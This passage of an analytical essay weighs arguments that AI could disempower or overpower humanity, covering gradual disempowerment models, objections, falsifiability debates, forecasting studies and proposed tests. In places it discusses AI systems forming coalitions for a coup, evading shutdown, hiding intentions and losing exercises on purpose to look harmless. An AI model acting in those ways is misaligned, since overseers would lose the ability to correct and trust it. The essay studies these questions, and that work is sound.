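(1 − ε)·T₀ + ε·D

where T₀ describes what follows if the person acts as usual, D what follows if she does as the AI directs, and ε is the probability that she does as it directs. Reliance, ε, grows with use and fades with disuse. An AI can therefore use the influence it has to gain more, without force and without much initial power. The model leaves out the way a sensible person often uses advice. A driver whose phone tells her to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third road, so the model probably exaggerates how much control she loses.

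In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyze groups in terms of decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who get their way if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AIs replace people.

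| People on the committee | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with only AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

After two replacements, people still have a majority, but they have lost nine of the ten coalitions that could win without an AI's vote, so influence can fall much faster than headcount. The table would not show another danger that Moon and Boudreaux identify, that of AI choosing the options. If five people voted only on proposals that an AI had selected, the table would still count all ten coalitions as under human control.

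They define the end state as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator also fits that description, so it matters who is in the coalition. It also matters whether anyone can undo the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A committee that can dismiss its AI members doesn't meet that definition. Both models help define gradual disempowerment, but neither shows that it is happening.

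### Who would still own everything

Tom Davidson makes the strongest objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if wages disappear, all income goes to the people who own capital. Their AI advisers can invest the money, and if AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Because people would have most of the money, they would also decide which culture is profitable. He accepts that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but asks how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would lose it too, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

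Rough arithmetic supports him. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's wealth. If all income came from capital and was divided in proportion to wealth, and the economy grew tenfold, they would receive the equivalent of 25% of today's national income, more than they get now. But they would receive only 2.5% of national income in the larger economy, so they could be richer than ever and still have very little influence.

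Defenders reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates. But British kings didn't lose their power smoothly or unnoticed, which weakens the example. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Those kings lost to people who wanted power and could threaten them. If AI also has to threaten people to gain power, gradual disempowerment starts to resemble conquest, the scenario it was supposed to replace.

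A better reply is that leaders may see the danger and still fail to cooperate. A president might accept an AI-run army today because a rival has one, and leave the problem of controlling it to a successor. Davidson himself works out a version that he found more convincing than he expected. About twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, including the belief that AIs deserve resources of their own. These AIs don't seek power, but they don't quite serve people's interests. Davidson doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, because people would have years to improve it using millions of AI researchers.

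His objection matters a great deal for the takeover premise, because if a small human elite keeps control, AI hasn't displaced humanity, even though the outcome may be terrible for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that most people could lose their influence, but their case that everybody would is much weaker.

Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but little that improves them, and they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain any revolt. Past disruptions produced organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who won limits on the use of AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so Europe might protect workers while the United States doesn't.

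This is a fair criticism of any story that presents the outcome as inevitable. But the examples also illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The writers won because studios needed scripts and couldn't yet get good ones without them. Employers could replace the Luddites with machines, and the government sent soldiers to protect the machines, so the Luddites lost. People are most likely to resist successfully while they are still needed, but most of them may not yet see a reason to resist.

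### Which came first

The dates of these accounts don't fit very well with the idea that defenders invented them to rescue a failing argument. In that case, the accounts should have appeared only after the argument got into trouble.

| Year | New account | Pressure on the picture of one dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bostrom on harmful evolution without a central power | |
| 2008 | | Robin Hanson debates Yudkowsky and expects many AI projects to advance together |
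| 2014 | Bostrom's multipolar chapter | Christiano's arithmetic on small projects |
| 2016 | Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", in which companies run without people | |
| 2019 | Christiano's two failures | Kokotajlo reports often hearing that one AI winning alone is "very unrealistic" |
| 2021 | Critch's production web | |
| 2024 | Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | |
| 2025 | Gradual disempowerment | |

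The general idea of gradually losing control to machines is older still. In 1863, a century before Good described an intelligence explosion, the novelist Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper that people were becoming a little more subservient to machines every day. Christiano wrote in 2019 that none of his concerns were novel, and Critch lists several predecessors.

But the detailed argument that institutions serve people because they depend on them, and that the economy, culture and the state would fail together, came long after the criticism. The emphasis on gradual routes also came later. Bostrom gave most of *Superintelligence* to a single dominant system and one chapter to a world of many. The dates show that defenders did not invent the gradual routes to escape criticism, but defenders could still have promoted these older ideas for that reason.

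### What the new accounts predict

Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall as AI replaces workers. Anyone who expects widespread automation would predict the same, so the prediction is not novel in Lakatos's sense. Labour's share in the United States also fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before language models could do office work.

The prediction about state revenue is more distinctive. As governments come to depend less on taxing workers, they should become less responsive to citizens, even in rich democracies where nobody has staged a coup. Ordinary economics doesn't imply this, and people who think voting is protection enough would not expect it. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing countries that automate at different speeds, but no such comparison exists yet, and the dispute about oil states shows that even decades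 of data may not settle the question.

Delegation of decisions is the easiest sign of gradual loss of control to observe, but the hardest to interpret. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, however, people who use AI to write all their code may be more powerful as a result, so a count of delegated tasks doesn't show whether people are gaining or losing power. The theory more specifically implies that people will find it increasingly hard to take decisions back when they want to, which is why Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether organisations still can.

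### Whether anyone gave up the old premise

Defenders have responded in different ways. Christiano treated conquest by one AI as unlikely, but said he would expect something closer to it if progress were fast enough. Kulveit and colleagues made an argument that doesn't rely on it. Mowshowitz kept that scenario, and in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he calls the gradual route "far from the only way things could go horribly wrong" and expects several others to be faster. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* likewise presents gradual loss of control as a danger that would remain even if developers prevented AI from seeking power. Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the original claim.

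So the community as a whole added premises, while some of its members changed which one they relied on. This makes it hard to accuse any particular person of retreating. Prominent people also still believe in conquest by one AI, so a critic who refutes it shouldn't have to accept the reply that nobody serious ever held that view.

### Why several routes are safer than one

A claim that one of several things will happen is at least as probable as the likeliest of them. Suppose that conquest by one AI has a 5% chance, conquest by many AIs 10%, and gradual disempowerment 15%. The chance of at least one is between 15%, if the smaller risks arise only in cases that the largest already covers, and 30%, if no two can happen together. If they are independent, it is

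1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 27%

If a critic proved that no single AI could conquer the world, this figure would fall only to 23.5%. To refute the whole claim, the critic would have to refute every route, including any that defenders add later.

This reasoning is legitimate. A doctor can be surer that a patient will die of something than that he will die of a stroke. But the broader claim is safer because it is less specific about what will happen. Adding scenarios also invites a mistake that mirrors Yudkowsky's Multiple Stage Fallacy. If people are reluctant to give any scenario less than a 5% chance, then listing twenty independent scenarios produces a 64% chance that at least one of them will happen, however far-fetched they are. Optimists can make the same mistake with the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues.

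The routes also call for different responses. Davidson argues that a gradual loss of influence would leave people time to study it and react, whereas a sudden takeover might not. Someone defending the AI risk argument therefore can't add the gradual risk to the total and then use that total to argue for emergency measures that would only prevent a sudden takeover.

### Ad hoc or progress

The case for calling the change ad hoc is that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. In the best-known version of the argument, a single AI outwits the world. After AI arrived gradually from several companies, proponents came to favour a danger that fits that pattern. The new version is also compatible with people getting richer and AI doing what its developers ask, and no one may be able to say when things went wrong. A theory of disempowerment through prosperity could end up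 explaining every outcome after the fact, which was Lakatos's complaint about Marxism.

The shift from one dominant AI to gradual loss of control can be seen as progress because Bostrom described a version of the newer argument before the criticism, and because the newer work adds a mechanism where the old argument often had only an analogy. The claim that states neglect people they don't need can be true or false, and it has consequences that no theory of conquest has. The newer work also answers what happens if developers succeed in making AI that doesn't seek power, which the older argument left open. But gradual disempowerment needs evidence about economics and politics that its defenders mostly don't have, and it gives up the prediction that everyone will die at once.

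The second case is somewhat stronger. The gradual accounts mostly reach a similar conclusion through a separate argument with its own origins, rather than by repairing the argument for conquest. But they aren't yet progressive in Lakatos's sense, because their one distinctive prediction, about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes, hasn't been tested.

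## Observations that would count against the two premises

Building far-superhuman AI once would prove the feasibility premise, but no number of failed attempts could refute it. The same was true of human flight for centuries. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, and each crashed prototype showed only that one design was bad. Failed attempts can still count as evidence that people will never build far-superhuman AI.

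The takeover premise is harder to test. A successful takeover would confirm it, but too late for the result to be useful. Decades of peace with a superintelligence wouldn't refute it, because the system might be able to overpower humanity but have no reason to. A timely test therefore has to measure ability separately from goals. The obvious way is to instruct AI systems to defeat a team of defenders in a simulated conflict and see whether they can.

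### What people could observe

The table lists observations that would count against each version of the two premises. Each factor is how many times more likely the observation would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Dividing the odds that the claim is true by the factor gives the new odds. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim has odds of 4 to 1, and a factor of 2 cuts these to 2 to 1, or 67%. The factors and dates are rough judgments.

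| Version | Observation against it | By when | Factor | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in principle | Detailed simulations of mouse brains never behave like mice. | 2060 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Feasible in practice | AI's results on all kinds of work stay flat for ten years while training compute grows a thousandfold. | 2037 | 3 | 57% |
| Feasible in practice | AI is superhuman only at tasks with checkable answers. | 2035 | 2 | 67% |
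| Feasible soon after human-level AI | AI does nearly all AI research for five years, and progress doesn't speed up. | 2035 | 5 | 44% |
| Loss of control by any route | Twenty years after AI takes over most paid work, people still regularly overrule and replace it. | 2055 | 3 | 57% |
| Conquest by many AIs | Large teams of AIs keep losing realistic exercises to people with equally good AI. | 2032 | 2 | 67% |
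| Conquest by one AI | An AI a full year ahead of the defenders' AI keeps losing such exercises. | 2032 | 4 | 50% |

The factor of 3 for a plateau is the ratio of two guesses. A plateau like this has perhaps a 60% chance of happening if people can never build far-superhuman AI, and perhaps a 20% chance if they can, since AI research has stalled before. The same guesses imply that someone who is 80% confident that people can build it should become 89% confident if no plateau occurs. A defender who counts each year of progress in her favour should therefore become less confident if progress stops.

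Multiplying all these factors together would count some of the evidence twice, because a plateau would also make AI lose the exercises.

### How a defender could deflect each result

The mouse test assumes that researchers have recorded everything in a brain that affects behaviour. If the test failed, a defender of the premises could say that they had missed some hormone or some process inside the cells, and for the first few decades she would probably be right. AI also doesn't have to copy a brain, so a failure would be only weak evidence against the premises.

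A plateau counts against the premise only if researchers used the extra compute on methods with a fair chance of working. Defenders of the premise could reply that researchers were using the wrong kind of network, and Marcus and LeCun might well agree. This reply is reasonable if every company used the same design for the whole decade, but much less so if hundreds of groups tried different ones. A halt caused by a ban or a lack of money would show very little. In late 2026 there is no sign of a plateau in software tasks, where AI's time horizon has been doubling every few months.

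The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks lets both sides explain away unwelcome results. A defender of the premises can blame the judges when AI's open-ended work gets poor marks, and a sceptic can decide that a task was checkable all along once AI has mastered it. They could prevent this by naming the tasks in advance, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's staff would use.

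If AI-run research brings no acceleration, a defender will probably say that the automated researchers had too few chips for their experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's less optimistic model predicts. But the defender would then be conceding that superintelligence has to wait for new factories, which is most of what opponents claimed. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up is only weak evidence that AI-run research brings no acceleration, because people were still involved in most of the work.

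The exercises assume that the simulated world resembles the real one and that the AI does its best. A defender of the premises could object that the rules left out technologies nobody has discovered yet, or that the AI lost on purpose to look harmless. Training the AI on the exercise would make deliberate losing harder to keep up. A defender could still respond to any loss by saying that the next model will win.

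The organisers could address that excuse with a handicap, as chess players do. They would give the attacking AI more computers, or a longer head start, until it won half the time, and then repeat this with each new model. If the handicap shrank steadily, conquest would look more plausible every year. If it stayed the same through several generations of much better AI, it would no longer be convincing to say that the next model might succeed. The handicap would also measure the gap that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines between what AI can do and what people can prevent, neither of which has an agreed scale.

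A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument can say that people who seem to be in charge have only formal power, or that the process needs another twenty years. The test Moon and Boudreaux recommend, taking decisions back from AI, would address the first reply. Addressing the second requires a deadline set in advance.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. If he is right, a system should be able to pass this test by about 2029.

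The date is well chosen. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the 1.7 he calculated in 1915. An AI that produced the 1.7 figure couldn't have remembered it from its training, though it could have read how far Mercury strays from Newton's predictions.

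The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, as could a hint from organisers who already know it. If ten thousand copies of the system each produced a theory of gravity, finding Einstein's among them would prove little unless the system itself had picked it out.

A pass would be strong evidence against the view that AI can't invent new concepts, and anyone who doubts that people can build AI as good as the best scientists should become much more confident that they can. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use for training, so the system might just be a poor model. Neither result would be much evidence about takeover, since a great scientist can have little power over events, as Einstein did when he finished the theory during a war that he opposed and couldn't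 stop.

### Barnett and Kokotajlo on falsifiability

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained in an online discussion that researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute rarely say what they expect to happen before AI kills everyone. He accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to people who put the chance of doom above 80% without making predictions that others could check beforehand. His own estimate was below 20%.

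Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and that the rival is then equally unfalsifiable. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until it is too late, the lack of a test doesn't count against either view.

Another participant objected with two theories, that Jesus will return and that he won't. A return tomorrow would refute the second theory, but a day without one would refute neither, so the two aren't equally open to refutation. Kokotajlo answered that someone who believes Jesus will return must give some probability to a return tomorrow. Each day without one is then slight evidence against that belief, and enough such days would nearly refute it.

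This works only if the believer attaches dates to her view. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will take over within twenty years of reaching human level, spread evenly over the period. After ten quiet years she should be down to

0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

Someone who predicts a catastrophe but sets no deadline might hardly change her mind after ten uneventful years. Kokotajlo is right that two theories with the same predictions are equally hard to test. But Barnett's complaint still holds, because a person who is very confident of a catastrophe and predicts nothing distinctive before it gives others very little reason to share her confidence.

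Some participants defended the institute by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps to them. For example, chemists can often name the stable products of a reaction even when they can't observe the short-lived stages in between. Barnett accepted the example but pointed out that chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium. Nobody has comparable evidence about where AI development ends.

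Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further, arguing that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. That is true of a single forecast, but survivors could compare forecasters. If the deadline passed without a catastrophe, someone who had forecast 5% would have given the actual outcome 19 times as much probability as someone who had forecast 95%. But this comparison would come very late, and if the catastrophe in question were extinction, it could never favor the pessimists, because no one would be left to make it. The essay sensibly recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether models above a certain level of capability resist correction.

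### Eight weeks of looking for a decisive question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually thorough attempt to find out what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The institute found the eleven concerned participants mainly through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

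The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants then made forecasts on 33 of the best questions, spending ten minutes on each, and on four questions they spent an hour each.

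An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
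| AI beats people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups largely agreed about whether people will build very capable AI this century, but disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people in every field, whether it would have dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They were also far apart on the chance of AI killing 60% of people, so the sceptics' doubts were not only about the difficulty of finding the last survivors.

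The definition of catastrophe leaves out AI that rules over living people, so the headline figures provide little evidence about the weaker takeover claims. In a comment on the project's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people were following advisers that really served their interests. The 405-year gap may partly reflect different answers to that question.

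### How much the best questions explained

The next table shows four of the cruxes, all with a deadline of 2030. Each cell in the last two columns gives the group's median risk of catastrophe if the event happens, then the risk if it doesn't.

| Event | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk: sceptics | Risk: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
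| The compute needed for the best results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 32% / 23.1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the later one about ten times worse | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 17% / 23.4% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |

METR's finding was the best question for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake gave catastrophe 0.2% and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried. If it didn't, Yael would relax and the gap would narrow to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

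0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That gap is only about 5% smaller than the one the groups started with. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale.) Most of the convergence would come from nothing happening, and the question runs until the end of 2030.

No question could have moved the sceptics much on average. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that will raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to someone who is 99.9% sure of doom. We should therefore expect small average changes from confident people, whether or not they are stubborn.

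Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did. The concerned group would be much less worried if alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated such a change as a sign of good new evidence, and that neither group trusted the other to recognise good evidence.

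The forecasts are also unstable, so what people say would change their minds is a rough guide to what will. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the two disasters, their median forecast was that such events would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting point, perhaps because early disasters might provoke a serious response. Individual forecasts ranged from 6% to 90%.

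### Which of the questions have come true

AI has now solved two Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and the latter was also on Hilbert's list. Researchers at Open Philanthropy decide whether the forecast event has occurred, but it seems to have happened four years early. Both the sceptics and the concerned group had thought it unlikely, though the sceptics gave it twice the probability. By their own account, it should barely change either group's views, because both already expected very capable AI by 2100 and a proof is weak evidence about whether AI could defeat anyone.

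In the institute's larger tournament of 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to trust the sceptics less about the speed of progress, though the experts' forecast was also too late. Forecasters also considered whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030. Such a fall would have reassured both groups, but Alphabet's infrastructure budget alone makes it look very unlikely.

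The lack of agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it may seem, because working with an opponent often doesn't clearly change a scholar's beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had done so said their beliefs had changed. Another 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. On existential risk, opposing guests rarely disagreed about present facts or values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. It is encouraging that evidence can in principle settle such questions, though evidence about whether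 people could recover from losing to a superintelligence may come too late.

### The joint statement

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) lists points on which three of the people behind AI 2027 agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors think superintelligence could arrive within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change.

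Even so, both sides agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also accept that AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, and that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the others largely about when such AI will arrive and how quickly it will spread.

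Most of this agreement is about policy or events still years away, so little of it has been settled yet. The prediction about routine tasks can't be settled before 2029, although every model fell short in Hong's 2026 test.

According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and whether the condition has been met depends on how one reads "fairly general-purpose". AI agents now finish software jobs that take people days, but in November 2026 Narayanan and his co-authors still described a wide gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work. A list of twenty errands for the assistant to complete, written in 2025, would have been a better test.

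In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, ending with models so capable that opponents' claims about what AI can't do no longer matter. They call this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The prediction will have failed if no such loop has begun by 2035. There would also be strong evidence against it if AI had been doing nearly all AI research for several years by then and progress was no faster than before.

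## Which capability premises belong to the core and which to the belt

Yudkowsky and Soares put the speed of AI progress in Lakatos's protective belt, since they have in effect said that they would keep their argument even if AI research never accelerated. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call a very rapid takeoff "decently likely" but say that their case doesn't depend on it. Their case requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us.

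Three questions help to sort the other premises:

- Does the risk argument collapse without the premise?
- Have defenders revised it when challenged?
- Do they hold it by decision or because of evidence?

The last question is the hardest because the two cases can look alike to an outsider. The best guide is what defenders have said and when they said it.

### Speed

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (February 2019), Adamczewski argued that three conclusions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in capability: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers couldn't make AI safe by trial and error, and that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people. By then Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the assumption of a jump but still thought misaligned AI could gradually push human values aside. *Disentangling arguments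 for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019) names Christiano and Hanson as critics of the idea that AI would improve very quickly and discontinuously.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that people had only become less confident in a sudden jump and hadn't changed their basic assumptions. Both descriptions can be right. Someone who lowers her probability of a jump from 70% to 20% still thinks a jump is possible, but she can no longer base a confident forecast on it. As a commenter on Adamczewski's post pointed out, she might also keep working on the danger because a 20% chance of catastrophe is worth preparing for.

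The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, took longer to separate its case from the claim of a fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Collier called fast takeoff a key part of MIRI's earlier story. She recalled Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it spent years there. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that MIRI had long talked about rapid self-improvement, but that the argument didn't need it. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has won. Harms found the book personally useful for showing this, which suggests that it hadn't been obvious even inside MIRI.

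Collier conceded in the comments that she had described MIRI's view as too extreme. But she pointed out that the AI in the story still gains the ability to escape almost overnight and takes over the world within months. She thinks that if progress is gradual, the risk could still be serious but doom would not be certain, because people could learn from earlier systems that resemble the dangerous one.

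Her narrower point is convincing. The claim that AI could overpower humanity doesn't depend on fast progress, but the claim that every attempt to prevent this will fail needs a further assumption, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that hides its intentions. The speed of progress therefore belongs to the belt of the takeover premise, but is much closer to the core of the book's claim of near-certainty.

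A few defenders still argue for the jump. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, Steven Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that researchers will find a much more powerful kind of AI. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but his exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Suitcases are a weak precedent for AI, since nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on improving them. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen wants debates about AI safety to rely less on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff because they are so unclear. Better terms would help, but people who drop the old ones should first say how the predictions they made using those terms turned out.

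### Numbers, routes and dates

Kokotajlo's January 2021 retraction also changed how many AIs the danger involved. In the original post, Kokotajlo had asked whether a single project could gain a decisive advantage. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* named a version of Christiano's "going out with a bang" as the most plausible catastrophe. Kokotajlo explained in a comment that this meant powerful AIs forming a coalition and launching a coup.

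Yudkowsky and Soares still think one AI could win, but they don't insist that only one will try. Harms quotes their supplement as saying that whether a single dominant AI will emerge "seems like a hard call", and the book mentions the possibility of thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. They also argue that slow progress wouldn't prevent a takeover, using an analogy to people who raise dragons as slaves. However slowly the dragons grow up, one day "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has any evidence about dragons, whereas developers have made real AIs more controllable by finding and fixing faults. The analogy also assumes the takeover premise, because everyone already knows a grown dragon can roast people.

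The method of building superintelligence is in the belt too. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that superintelligence might require only models three or four times larger than today's, or an entirely different design and a decade of research. According to Collier, Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks.

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first one would be ready in six years. They also note that Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, and in 2033 when asked two years later.

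The comparison with Szilard is fair as far as dates go, but his warning had a measurement behind it that Yudkowsky and Soares's lacks. By the time of his letter, Szilard had helped to show by experiment that a splitting uranium atom releases more than one neutron, which a chain reaction requires. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know where the corresponding thresholds for AI are, or how close anyone is to them.

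### Decision or evidence

All of these defenders still claim that people can build far-superhuman AI and that such AI could overpower humanity by some route. Collier suspects that they have decided not to give these claims up. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because the conclusions haven't changed at all since 2008, though the technology has changed completely.

Much of her complaint is about AI's goals. It has less force against the feasibility premise, because the original reasons for that premise concerned brains and physics, which haven't changed since 2008. Progress in AI since then has made the premise more likely, so its defenders have had little reason to revise it.

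Her complaint has more force against the takeover premise. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we know" smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous and treat this as one of the easy calls, but they don't say there what observation would make them doubt it. Carlsmith assigns only a 40% probability to his premise that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity. So a premise in one defender's hard core can be an uncertain estimate for another. The table describes the argument as its defenders generally make it.

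| Version | Does the argument need it? | Have defenders revised it? | Why do they hold it? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in principle | Yes. Nobody can build what physics forbids. | No | Evidence: brains exist, and machines have looser limits. | Core |
| Feasible in practice | Yes. An AI that nobody can build is harmless. | Only the dates and methods | Mostly evidence, from progress in AI | Core |
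| Feasible soon after human-level AI | No. Slow progress could lead to the same place. | Yes, by 2019 | Disputed evidence about returns to research | Belt |
| Loss of control by any route | Yes. Otherwise people stay in charge. | No, though they have added routes | Argument and analogy, and for some of them apparently decision | Core |
| Conquest by many AIs | No. Gradual disempowerment would remain. | Kokotajlo moved towards it in 2021. | Argument about numbers and coordination | Belt |
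| Conquest by one AI | No. Many AIs could do it together. | Yes. Some dropped it, and others call it optional. | Argument from speed | Belt |

The "core" entries for feasibility apply to the usual argument, which is about AI far more capable than people. They don't apply to accounts such as Kasirzadeh's, which need only moderately capable AI.

### One general claim

The table roughly matches the view that the core is a single general claim, that AI can become more powerful than humanity, and that speed, route and the number of systems belong to the belt. This view fits what defenders have done since 2019 better than the alternative views do. It also explains why refuting one scenario rarely changes their minds.

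This version of the core is weak because it combines the two capability premises, which makes the step from ability to power easy to miss. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs will improve "until they surpass us", they could mean that AIs will be better than people at prediction and planning, or that AIs will have more power than people. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the step from the first claim to the second.

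### Only a conditional

Another view puts in the core only the conditional claim that such AI will be dangerous if anyone builds it. The book's central thesis has this form: if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

This describes the book accurately but leaves out too much of the risk argument, because a conditional describes a risk only if its first part might come true. "If anyone builds a perpetual motion machine, the oil companies will go bankrupt" is probably right, but it is no reason to sell oil shares. Anyone who wants governments to act soon also needs the feasibility premise.

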